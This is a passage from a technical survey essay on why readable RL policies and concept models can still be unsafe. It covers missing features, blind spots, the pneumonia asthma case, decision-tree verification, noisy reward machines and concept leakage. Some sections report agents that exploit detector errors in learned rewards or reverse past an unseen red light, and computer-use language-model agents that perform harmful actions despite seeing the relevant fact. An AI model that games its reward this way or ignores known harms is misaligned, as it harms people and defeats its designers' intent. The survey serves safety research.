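Reading the first tree carefully would not reveal the problem, because the tree describes the robot's movements correctly and completely. A verifier whose model contains only positions could not express the requirement that the vase stay intact. If an engineer added the vase to the model, the verifier would immediately find a counterexample, such as a vase at (3, 1). Formal methods can therefore catch this kind of harm, but only if someone thinks to include the vase in the model.

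As with the trampled flower bed, neither the score nor the abstraction error reveals the problem while the reward doesn't depend on the vase. If the owners later subtract 10 points for each broken vase, the robot will lose about 3 points per run on average. Retraining with the same features could not reduce that loss as long as the robot still had to reach the goal.

### Side effects of incomplete models

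Some research on such harms comes from automated planning, where a program uses a model of the world to work out a course of action. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, studied models that leave out some possible outcomes of an action. In one example, a robot travels on a pavement next to a street and slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the model ignores sliding, the plan contains no action for a robot in the street, so the robot has to make a new plan while in traffic.

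One method uses the full model only in states likely to lead to danger and a simplified model elsewhere. In three test problems, this greatly reduced side effects without slowing the planner down. But people have to supply the list of features that mark a state as dangerous.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) review negative side effects, which they define as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when an agent operates in the open world. For example, a self-driving car may pass every safety test and still splash pedestrians, because driving fast through puddles is optimal if only travel time counts.

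Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm even when its goal is reasonable. In Boston, seagulls standing in the road stopped self-driving cars. The owners wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' programming did not include the fact that birds fly off when a car edges forward.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including whether the damage is reversible, whether the agent could have avoided it and whether it prevents the agent from finishing its task. A broken vase, for example, is irreversible and avoidable, and doesn't prevent the agent from finishing. They say that side effects that leave the task unaffected are typically hard to identify at the design stage. Another property is whether the agent can observe the effect. Even if a robot's sensors register a scratch on the wall, it may have no information that scratches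 are bad.

Most of the remedies that Saisubramanian and colleagues review depend on the state description. One method asks the user which features the agent may change, and others penalise the agent for moving the environment too far from a baseline, such as its starting state. If the vase is not among the features, breaking it changes none of them, so the agent receives no penalty. For agents with limited features, they suggest that people modify the environment instead, which in the grid could mean moving the vase.

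An agent can still do harm after it is given the missing information. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where one fact makes the requested action harmful. In one set of runs with a DeepSeek model, the agent had received the page with this fact before it decided, according to server logs. It still carried out the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on the set-up. These agents are large language models, and a small decision tree would fail for different reasons. But a tree can also leave out a feature it was given, if using that feature doesn't increase the reward.

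### Blind spots

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to find such failures after training. They considered agents trained in a simulator that lacks some features of the real world, so that many real states correspond to one simulator state. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action there would be unacceptable in at least one of the corresponding real states. In their example, a car trained in a simulator without ambulances keeps driving on a real road when it should pull over, because the situation looks the same to the car with or without an ambulance.

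By this definition, 7 of the 8 positions from which the vase robot moves are blind spots. The exception is the last one, from which it enters the goal.

One observed accident proves that a state is a blind spot, but safe observations can't rule it out, however many there are. If the robot in the grid enters a particular cell in each of 50 runs, the chance that it never hits the vase is (22/23)⁵⁰, or about 11%.

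Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect feedback from an expert who can perceive the missing features, then train a classifier to predict which states are blind spots. The agent asks for help in those states. They tested the method on two simple games, using a simulated expert. In one, based on Flappy Bird, the pipes are copper or steel, but the agent cannot tell which. It loses 100 points if it flies high near a low copper pipe. The table gives the results for a lenient expert, who objects only to the more serious mistakes.

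| How the agent gets help | Reward | Steps on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on corrections of the agent's own play | −125.44 | 14% |
| Classifier trained on the expert's demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Same demonstrations, after the expert reviewed where the agent would have acted differently | −373.46 | 5% |

Corrections worked best because they came from dangerous situations the agent got itself into. The expert flies low from the start, so its demonstrations contain few of these situations. The agent with the reviewed demonstrations did even worse than one that never asked.

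The method also assumes that blind spots are related to features the agent has. This is reasonable for ambulances, which tend to be large and have distinctive colours. In the grid, the vase's position is random and unrelated to any feature. The classifier could at best mark nearly the whole route, so the robot would have to ask for help at almost every step.

Later research has tried to infer from an agent's behaviour which features it lacks. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) does this in a small grid world and also estimates what the agent assumes about a missing feature. For instance, the method may infer that the agent doesn't observe an object's colour and acts as if the object were green. In tests where 30% of the actions were noisy, the method had to allow for that noise explicitly, or it counted random errors as additional blind spots.

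In a more realistic simulation from *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (Pilone and Bucchioni, 2026), a satellite has to photograph another object in orbit without entering a keep-out zone around it. It can move between 30 viewpoints or save fuel by drifting. Drifting takes it to places between the viewpoints, but its state description records only the last viewpoint it was sent to. A planner that used this description calculated manoeuvres from the wrong starting position, and the satellite entered the zone in 32.5% of episodes.

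A second agent, which learned by trial and error, received penalties for these entries. Since it could not distinguish safe drifts from dangerous ones, it almost stopped drifting and used 12.6 m/s of fuel (measured by the change in speed the fuel produces). A planner that drifted in 63% of its decisions used 3.4 m/s. When the reward penalizes the harm, a missing feature can make an agent overcautious instead of dangerous.

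### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of a readable model with a dangerous omission comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models produced readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

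The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the models' features described the patients and left out the care they received. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home, where they would have been at much higher risk.

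The researchers decided against using their most accurate models, which were neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate type of readable model to the same data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and people can view each score as a graph. This model also treated asthma as protective, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, notes that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so someone who read all its rules would have found only the asthma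 problem.

The doctors could spot the error because asthma was on the feature list and the model's conclusion about it contradicted what they knew. The vase robot's tree contains nothing that would alert a reader to a problem in this way.

### Should one delete a suspect feature?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues mentioned removing asthma and retraining as one way to fix a neural network. They also warned that removing features and retraining a model can change the graphs for the remaining features, because features are correlated.

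Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthma lowers the recorded death rate by 5 percentage points and wheezing has no effect of its own. Suppose also that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 10% of patients who don't. Removing the asthma feature and retraining the model would make wheezing appear to lower the death rate by 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 points. The model would then underestimate the risk of wheezing patients, and it would be harder to see why.

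Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore advises keeping suspect features during training, so that the model is "as biased as it can be", and deleting or editing their scores afterwards. In the example, the asthma score would account for all 5 points and the wheezing score would be zero, so setting the asthma score to zero would remove the effect.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi reached a similar conclusion about discrimination. Yale Daily News (2021) explains their "train then mask" technique with a model that identifies basketball players. If the model trains without gender, height takes over part of gender's influence, so the technique keeps gender in the model during training and hides it afterwards.

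In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to the pneumonia data. They built a tool for editing models of this type and, with a physician, used it to set the asthma score to zero. The tool also shows which other features are common among the affected patients. For example, a change to the score for patients over 100 mostly affects women.

An asthma score of zero means that asthma neither raises nor lowers the model's predicted risk. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative step and acknowledge that the true risk may be higher. The data can't show whether it is, because most of the asthma patients in it received intensive care. Estimating their risk without that care would require different data, which editing the model can't replace.

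Caruana's advice doesn't suit every model. Hiding the opponent after training made the Pong agent fail, but deleting the opponent and retraining worked, because the agent then relied on a correlated feature, the ball. Whether deleting a feature is safe depends on which remaining features the model will use instead.

### What does a proof about a readable policy prove?

Formal verification checks a policy by mathematical proof instead of test runs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a solver takes a trained policy and a safety property and returns a counterexample, a guarantee, or a list of the regions where the policy is unsafe.

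A query specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a solver looks for a state in the first range where the policy picks an action from the second. In their 2025 comparison of small policies, Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a LunarLander policy ever pushes the lander towards the ground when it is already close to it. If the solver finds such a state, the lander might crash. If it determines that none exists, it has proved that the policy never does this.

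For a decision tree, this is simple enough to do by hand. Take the following small tree, in which a negative vertical speed means that the lander is falling:

```
if vertical_speed < -0.3: fire main engine
else if angle > 0.2: fire right engine
else: do nothing
```

Suppose we ask whether the tree ever does nothing when the lander is below a height of 0.1 and its vertical speed is between −1 and −0.5. The tree does nothing only if the vertical speed is at least −0.3. The two ranges don't overlap, so the answer is no. This check covers infinitely many states, which test flights could never do.

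However, the answer concerns a single decision, so it doesn't prove that the lander will land safely. Kohler and colleagues write that designing queries to cover all risks is an open problem. They chose 500 queries per task at random because they wanted to measure how long verification takes, not to certify any policy.

To prove something about a whole flight, a verifier also needs a model of how actions change the state. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checks decision trees this way. It takes the set of all permitted starting states and splits it according to the tree's tests, so that the tree takes a single action in each piece. It then calculates where each piece could be one step later, and repeats this for up to 200 steps. If no piece leaves the safe region, the policy is safe from every starting state in the set.

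When a piece leaves the safe region, the method traces it back to earlier states and trains the tree further, starting from those states. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On a version of Mountain Car, where "safe" means reaching the top of the hill within 200 steps, the method turned unsafe trees into ones with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs.

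High scores did not imply safety. None of the CartPole trees with near-maximal scores could be proved safe for 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27 steps.

These proofs have a firm basis because both tasks are simulations and the features are the simulator's complete state. No extractor can go wrong, and nothing relevant is missing. A real lander has neither advantage. If it is falling at 0.8 but a faulty sensor reports 0.2, the small tree above does nothing. The proof about the tree still holds because it concerns the reported speed. If there is a boulder on the landing pad, no query can include it, because none of LunarLander's eight variables describes it.

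Distillation can also leave a gap, because properties proved for a tree that only imitates the policy in use may not hold for the policy itself. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, prove safety properties of trees that imitate neural networks. They then run the original networks in simulation to check whether the properties also hold there, and find deviations of less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are good evidence about the networks, but not a proof.

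### Abstractions that are built to be sound

Verifiers also merge states, because they could never check every state individually, but they merge them cautiously. An abstraction used for verification is sound if it includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't.

The simplest version of König and colleagues' method keeps a separate range for each variable. If a lander's height is between 1 and 2 and its vertical speed is between −0.5 and −0.3 per step, the method calculates that the next height is between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. But if the speed actually changes evenly from −0.3 at height 1 to −0.5 at height 2, the next height will be between 0.7 and 1.5. If heights below 0.6 are unsafe, the verifier raises a false alarm.

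The range the verifier calculates always contains the true one. König and colleagues point out that a "safe" verdict is therefore always a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be wrong. Some of the high-scoring CartPole trees may thus be safer than the verifier could prove.

The vase shows how this differs from leaving out a feature. A sound verifier treats missing information as a possible danger. If it didn't track the vase's position, it would have to allow for the vase being on any of the 23 cells, so it would report that the robot might break the vase on its first move and would not certify the tree. The same tree passes in a model whose states are just the robot's features, because that model contains no vase to break.

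An abstraction is sound only relative to a detailed model that someone has written. If that model has no vase in it, a sound abstraction of it won't have one either.

### Can perception be verified too?

Verification can cover the feature extractor's errors as well as the decision rule. A common way to bound these errors is conformal prediction, which uses a sample of measured errors. For example, if an engineer measures 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the bound, the next error has at least a 95% chance of falling within it. The verifier then treats each feature value as a range and checks every value in it. This guarantee requires the new error to arise under the same conditions as the sample.

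A single error bound for all states is often too cautious. If an extractor is usually accurate to within 1 unit but can be off by 5 at the edge of the image, the verifier has to allow for errors of up to 5 everywhere. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the bound vary with the state, which gave stronger safety guarantees on Mountain Car. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this by searching for the best way to divide the states into regions, each with its own bound.

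Such guarantees hold only with high probability, and small risks accumulate over a long run. If each step had an independent 95% chance of staying within the bound, a 200-step run would have about a 0.004% chance (0.95²⁰⁰) of staying within it throughout. To be 95% sure of the whole run without assuming independence, an engineer could require 99.975% at each step, but this needs far more data and usually a wider bound.

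Other researchers verify the whole path from image to action. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move within given limits, then uses those bounds to determine which states the system could reach.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a small network that generates images. Its inputs are the system's state and a few physical conditions such as lighting, and the verifier considers every image the network can produce within the chosen ranges. They tested the approach on emergency braking. With an earlier image generator for greyscale images, the best previous verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided, while theirs decided all of them. With colour images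 and their own generator, it decided over 80%. (A decided state may be either safe or unsafe.)

This is real progress on the accuracy of a policy's inputs, though Akinwande and colleagues note that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. Accurate inputs can still omit a feature that matters. The vase robot measures its own position perfectly and still breaks the vase in 30% of runs. A policy that takes in whole images could in principle respond to a vase, but a proof covers that response only if the image model can generate images of vases.

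Another approach is to leave the policy alone and add a safety filter that uses other information. Pilone and Bucchioni's filter uses their satellite's actual distance from the keep-out zone and its speed of approach. If a command might leave the satellite unable to brake in time, the filter changes the command as little as possible. The satellite entered the zone in 33% of episodes without the filter and in none of 2,000 episodes with it, which puts the true rate with the filter below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. The filter made up for the missing feature because its designers already knew which quantity mattered and could measure it.

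## What happens when a feature does not mean what its name says?

All the vase robot's features are accurate, and the harm comes from what the list omits. A feature can also be on the list and mislead. Take a Kangaroo agent that moves right whenever left_of(player, ladder) is true. Three faults could separate this name from what is happening on the screen:

- A wrong value: the extractor places the ladder 30 pixels from where it really is, so the predicate comes out true when it should be false.
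- A wrong grounding: the positions are correct, but the code behind left_of tests something other than what a reader would expect.
- Leakage: a network has learned to compute the predicate, and its output also depends on something else, such as a nearby monkey.

The text of the rule is the same in all three cases.

### Wrong values

Random errors of a few pixels did little harm to most of the SCoBots networks. Errors do more damage when an agent stores them, as happens with reward machines, which are small diagrams of a task's stages. For "fetch coffee, then go to the office", the stages are "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done". The agent moves to the next stage when a predicate such as at_coffee_machine becomes true, and its policy can depend on the stage, so one false signal affects every later decision. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes how such errors can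 quickly make the agent's estimate of its progress diverge from its actual progress.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what agents learn when their detectors are unreliable. In their simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of a grid contain gold and two contain worthless iron pyrite, and the robot can't tell the metals apart. A detector gives it the probability that each cell contains gold. For one of the pyrite cells, this probability is 0.6. The team compared three ways of using the detector:

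- "Naive" treats any probability of at least 50% as certainty. The robot typically dug at the pyrite cell, registered that it had gold, went straight to the depot and earned nothing.
- "Independent belief updating" keeps the probabilities but treats every dig as a new chance. In a cell with a probability of 0.3, the estimate after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.92 after seven. The true probability stays at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. The robot dug in the same places again and again.
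- "Temporal dependency modelling" estimates the stage from the whole history. In this example, it counts only the first dig in each cell. The robot dug in several cells before it went to the depot.

The reward machine was correct each time. Someone who read "once you have gold, go to the depot" would have found nothing to change.

In another test, the agent drives along a road with a traffic light to collect a package. If it crosses on red, it receives a penalty only when it gets home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. The light is red less than half of the time, so the naive method always concludes that the agent has not crossed on red. The agent learned to reverse through the intersection, including when the light was red.

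In a third test, the agent had to clean a kitchen where each of three chores had a one-in-three chance of being done already. Independent updating counts every step outside the kitchen as another one-in-three chance, so after t steps the estimated probability that each chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, or 98% after ten steps. The agent wandered around outside and never did the chores.

Which method did worse depended on the task. Independent updating handled the traffic light properly because it tracked the chance of a violation. In the kitchen, the naive method worked properly because it wrongly assumed that none of the chores had been done, so the agent went in to do them.

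Li and colleagues trained every agent on the true reward, so fooling a detector earned nothing by itself, although reversing past a light that the camera can't see does look like an exploit. They also proved that the choice of detector does not change which policy is best, since an agent can in principle learn to disregard the detector's output. The failures were therefore failures to learn the best policy. In a fourth test, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, agents even learned to avoid their detectors' errors. The detectors were least certain at the distance where a pillar only just counted as touched, and the agents could drive closer.

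When the detector also produces the reward, the agent has an incentive to exploit the detector's errors. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on labelled recordings, then let the agent compute its own reward from the classifier's output. If the classifier wrongly detects "at a red object" in an empty corner, standing there counts as success. The team judged the finished agents by the true meaning of each task, and their method did better than alternatives that learn whole tasks at once. That overall result doesn't rule out the possibility that agents exploited classifier errors in particular tasks.

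Even fairly accurate sensors can undermine a readable task description. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn such a description, called a reward machine, from experience. One method, which assumes that its sensors are always right, solved all three tasks in a grid of offices when the sensors were perfect. When a single relevant sensor was only 90% or 80% accurate, its performance dropped substantially, and it failed to converge on the hardest task, visiting four places in order. The team's own method, which accounts for sensor reliability, mostly performed as well as a correct reward machine written by hand.

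The learned machine even beat the handwritten one on the coffee task when three sensors were noisy. With the handwritten machine, every step slightly raises the estimated probability that the task is finished. An episode ends as soon as this estimate passes 50%, and lasts at most 500 steps. If each step added 0.15% of the remaining probability, the estimate would reach 53% after 500 steps. The learned machine slowed this build-up. An exact description of the task therefore worked less well than one adapted to the sensors' errors, and a reader could easily mistake such an adaptation for part of the task.

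### One name, several tests

Better sensors don't help when the name itself is ambiguous. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, compare what "left of" has to mean in three Atari games:

- In Kangaroo, the player is left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform.
- In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player can be left of a diver at any depth.
- In Skiing, the player is left of the flags if it is left of the midpoint between them.

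Earlier logic agents such as BlendRL used a separate handwritten test for each game.

Suppose a ladder stands at horizontal position 100 on the second floor of Kangaroo, the player is at 40 on the first floor, and the rule is "go right if left_of(player, ladder)". With the Kangaroo test, the predicate is false and the rule does not apply. With the Seaquest test, it is true, and the player walks towards a spot underneath a ladder it can't reach. In Skiing, if the flags are at 60 and 92, their midpoint is 76, so a player at 70 counts as left of the flags although it is already between them.

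Each test suits its own game, and the ordinary meaning of the name doesn't settle whether the floor should matter, so we can't treat one test as the true meaning and measure the others against it. Readers go wrong by assuming that the name is enough to predict what the agent will do. In π(s) = ρ(φ(s)), the text of ρ stays the same while φ changes, which changes the behaviour.

When people have written the test, the remedy is cheap, because they can print it next to the rule:

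```
left_of(player, ladder): player.x < ladder.x and same_platform(player, ladder)
```

A network that has learned the test offers no such line to print. Shindo and colleagues write that predicates trained only to increase the reward frequently match their names poorly or make no sense to people. (Their own method also rewards agreement with a generic definition from a language model.)

### Extra information in a decimal

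A learned feature can match its name in every case anyone checks and still carry more information than the name suggests. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* with a tiny artificial task that has two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂. The correct answer is "c₁ OR c₂", which is yes if at least one concept is present.

One experiment compared three concept bottleneck models. In the hard model, the part that recognises the concepts was trained separately from the part that gives the answer, and passed on only a yes or no for each concept. Its estimates for the concept c₁ were close to 0 or 1, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. In the two soft models, both parts were trained together. In the soft model with a moderate weight on getting the concepts right, the values for c₁ also varied with another concept, c₂,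 and with the answer. In the one with a hundredth of that weight, the values for c₁ were distributed more like the answer than like c₁ itself.

A simplified version with invented values shows how this works:

| c₁ | c₂ | Value of feature 1 | Rounded | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | yes |

Feature 1, rounded to the nearest whole number, always shows correctly whether c₁ is present. But its exact value also reveals whether c₂ is present, so the rule "answer yes if feature 1 is above 0.15" solves the task without feature 2. In this model, a value of 0.7 means that c₁ is present and c₂ is absent, but a person who sees it will take it to mean only that c₁ is probably present.

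The same could happen in a decision tree for an agent. Imagine a Kangaroo agent with a learned feature, ladder_right, and no feature for monkeys:

```
if ladder_right > 0.8: punch
else if ladder_right > 0.5: move right
else: move left
```

Suppose the network outputs 0.9 when there is a ladder to the right and a monkey close by, and 0.7 when there is only the ladder. A tree that punches only at the higher output is responding to the monkey, but a reader would see an agent that punches when it is very sure about a ladder.

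Training produces features that carry information beyond what their names describe because this improves the score, especially when the list of concepts lacks something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list has no concept for that. The model may learn to encode clues about spreading in the value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

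### Right answers from swapped features

Features can also swap meanings. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) connect leakage to "reasoning shortcuts", which Marconato and colleagues analysed in 2023. A model with a reasoning shortcut reaches correct answers through concepts that do not have their intended meaning.

In a very simple mismatch on the OR task, the network outputs c₂ under the name c₁ and c₁ under the name c₂. Every answer is still correct, because "c₁ OR c₂" is the same as "c₂ OR c₁". The swap involves no decimals, and the rule is exactly the one the designer wanted. Training that checks only the answers does not favor the correct names. Examples with a label for each concept would reveal the swap immediately, because each feature would match its label only half the time if the concepts were independent and equally likely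 to be present or absent.

Agents trained on reward without labels for their predicates are at particular risk. Suppose an agent playing Kangaroo uses the rule "move away if monkey_near or coconut_near", and the two learned predicates have been swapped. The swap doesn't change when the agent moves away, so it doesn't affect the score. If the agent's owner then makes a sensible edit to the rule, so that the agent punches when monkey_near is true, it will punch when a coconut is near and do nothing about monkeys.

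### How do researchers measure leakage?

Leakage is usually measured with mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity are removed by knowing another. Assume again that the two concepts in the OR task are independent and that each is present half of the time. The answer is then yes in three cases out of four, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing c₁ reduces this to 0.5 bits on average, so c₁ carries 0.31 bits about the answer. Feature 1, with its four values, determines the answer and so carries all 0.81 bits, and the 0.5 bits beyond what c₁ carries are leakage.

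Parisini and colleagues base two scores on this comparison. One measures how much excess information each feature carries about the task, and the other measures how much it carries about the other concepts. They report that these scores are much better than earlier measures at predicting how well a model responds when people correct its concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, compare the features with the full set of true concepts instead:

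leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the amount by which the model's concept values reduce uncertainty about the answer when the true concepts are already known. It can be estimated by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another that also receives the model's values, then comparing how well they predict. In tests on artificial data, the estimate generally fell as the amount of extra information was reduced. It was less stable with more noise and occasionally dropped below zero, which real leakage can't do.

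Kalampalikis and colleagues adapt a simpler measure from Marconato and colleagues. It is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible using only the true concepts. If the only concept is "top", and T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are equally common, no one can use it to identify the garment more than a third of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time must be using other information as well.

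These measures can disagree, even on the OR task. The table gives the quantities they are based on for three versions of feature 1. Feature 2 is exact in the first two columns and swapped in the third.

| | Exact feature | Feature with four values | Swapped features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with c₁ after rounding | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Excess information about the answer (Parisini and colleagues) | 0 | 0.5 bits | 0 |
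| Excess information about c₂ (Parisini and colleagues) | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information beyond all the true concepts (Makonnen and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy beyond the best possible (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are zero because c₁ and c₂ together already determine the answer. Those measures detect only information from outside the list of concepts, such as the spread of a cancer, so they miss information that is on the list but under the wrong name. Checking that each feature matches its name requires the comparisons with c₁ and c₂. All of these measures require labels for the true concepts.

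Researchers also disagree about whether yes-or-no features are safe from leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that a hard model can't leak by definition, while Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts leaked too, though more weakly. They may disagree because they define hard models differently. Parisini and colleagues' hard model learns its concepts without access to the task. If a network learned the concepts and the task together, it could still give a concept the wrong value in a few cases where doing so improved the answer.

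### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to how these models are trained. Training requires each concept to be recoverable from its own part of the network, but allows that part to contain other information too. In the extreme case, a part could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement, because the concept can be recovered from the image.

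This also makes corrections ambiguous. In the four-value example, suppose a person tells the model that c₁ is present. Feature 1 could become either 0.7 or 1.0, since both stand for "present", but they imply different things about c₂. In practice, many models set the underlying number to the 95th or 5th percentile of its usual range, whatever else that number encodes.

Almudévar and colleagues propose adding the missing restriction by training the model to predict each internal value from the true concept alone and penalizing any difference between the prediction and the actual value. For a yes-or-no concept, they pull the value towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Variation due to anything else, such as c₂ or the background, increases the penalty. Each answer has one target value, so it is also clear which value a correction should set. However, the penalty competes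 with the model's other training goals, so its weight determines how much extra information remains.

### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way. If people won't accept a large loss of accuracy, the practical goal is to control leakage.

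Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. "Sufficiency" requires the leaked information to cover everything in the input that the task needs and the concepts lack. "Localisation" requires the information about each named concept to stay in the part of the model that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage this, training includes a term for how well the model does the task when every concept is set to its true value.

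The main evidence comes from a collection of bird photographs. One model had to identify the species using only 22 concepts, and another had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Quality of the concept predictions (maximum 100) | 93.90 | 93.65 |

The larger model also benefited more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the smaller model. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.01.

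These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model insensitive to corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the larger model is equally readable. Five large weights can match between the models even if hundreds of small ones together decide many cases, and a gain of almost 26 percentage points comes from something unnamed. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can also explain only part of the task, and is much less accurate.

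Whether a reader can notice the extra information depends on where it goes. A reader who sees five hundred unnamed numbers, much like the neural half of BlendRL, knows that the explanation is incomplete, but the doctor with the corrupted tumour grade has no such warning. The strongest argument for allowing leakage is about separate channels, and it gives little support to hiding information inside a named feature. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts, without trying to refute it, that leakage may make it easier for models to learn shortcuts, which is the main concern for an agent like the one in Pong.

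### Corrections that make the output worse

Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They proved that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as nearly as one likes.

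Correcting a concept's value can make the output wrong, because the rest of the model may have adapted to the mistake. Suppose the right output is 1 when a concept is present. The model wrongly gives the concept a value of 0, but one of its unnamed numbers is 1 whenever this happens. The model adds the two and gets the right output, 0 + 1 = 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the unnamed number stays at 1 and the output becomes 1 + 1 = 2.

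The team also measured how often corrections did harm in practice, again with bird photographs. For each of 80 different lists of 50 concepts, they trained models with unnamed extra numbers. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The training term from the June paper worked as intended once all 50 concepts were correct, because the average error was then slightly lower than before any correction. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point. People rarely check 50 concepts, so they would usually stop partway through.

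Penalizing every correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy. The harm was common but usually small. The largest increase in error along the way averaged 0.0054 on the model's error measure, and the penalty cut this average to 0.0004. Harm was more frequent when the list of concepts left more of the task unexplained.

### From image classifiers to agents

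The mining robot, the reversing car and the different meanings of "left of" are examples from agents. The measurements of leakage, the dispute about whether it is benign and the figures on harmful corrections come from image classifiers or artificial data, so they are weak evidence of how common these problems are among agents.

The mechanism needs only features that are trained together with the task and a feature list that leaves out something useful. Agents with learned features often meet both conditions. They may be more vulnerable than classifiers, because a classifier usually has labels for its concepts, while an agent may have only the reward. Training can't hide information in the fixed code that computes distances and speeds for SCoBots, but it might still do so in a learned extractor that supplies the positions.

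The accuracy measure of Kalampalikis and colleagues also has a counterpart for agents, which is to compare an agent's score with the best score its named features allow. In the ring of four states described earlier, an agent that knows only whether its state is divisible by 3 can average at most 9.07. If an agent with just that feature and no memory averaged 9.5, the feature would have to carry more information than its name suggests. For a game like Pong, however, nobody knows the best score that a given list of features allows.

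Harmful corrections carry over most directly, because an ordinary decision tree can adapt to a faulty feature too. Imagine a Pong extractor that always places the ball 10 pixels too high. A tree trained on its output would learn to compensate:

```
if ball_height > paddle_height + 12: move up
else if ball_height < paddle_height + 8: move down
else: stay
```

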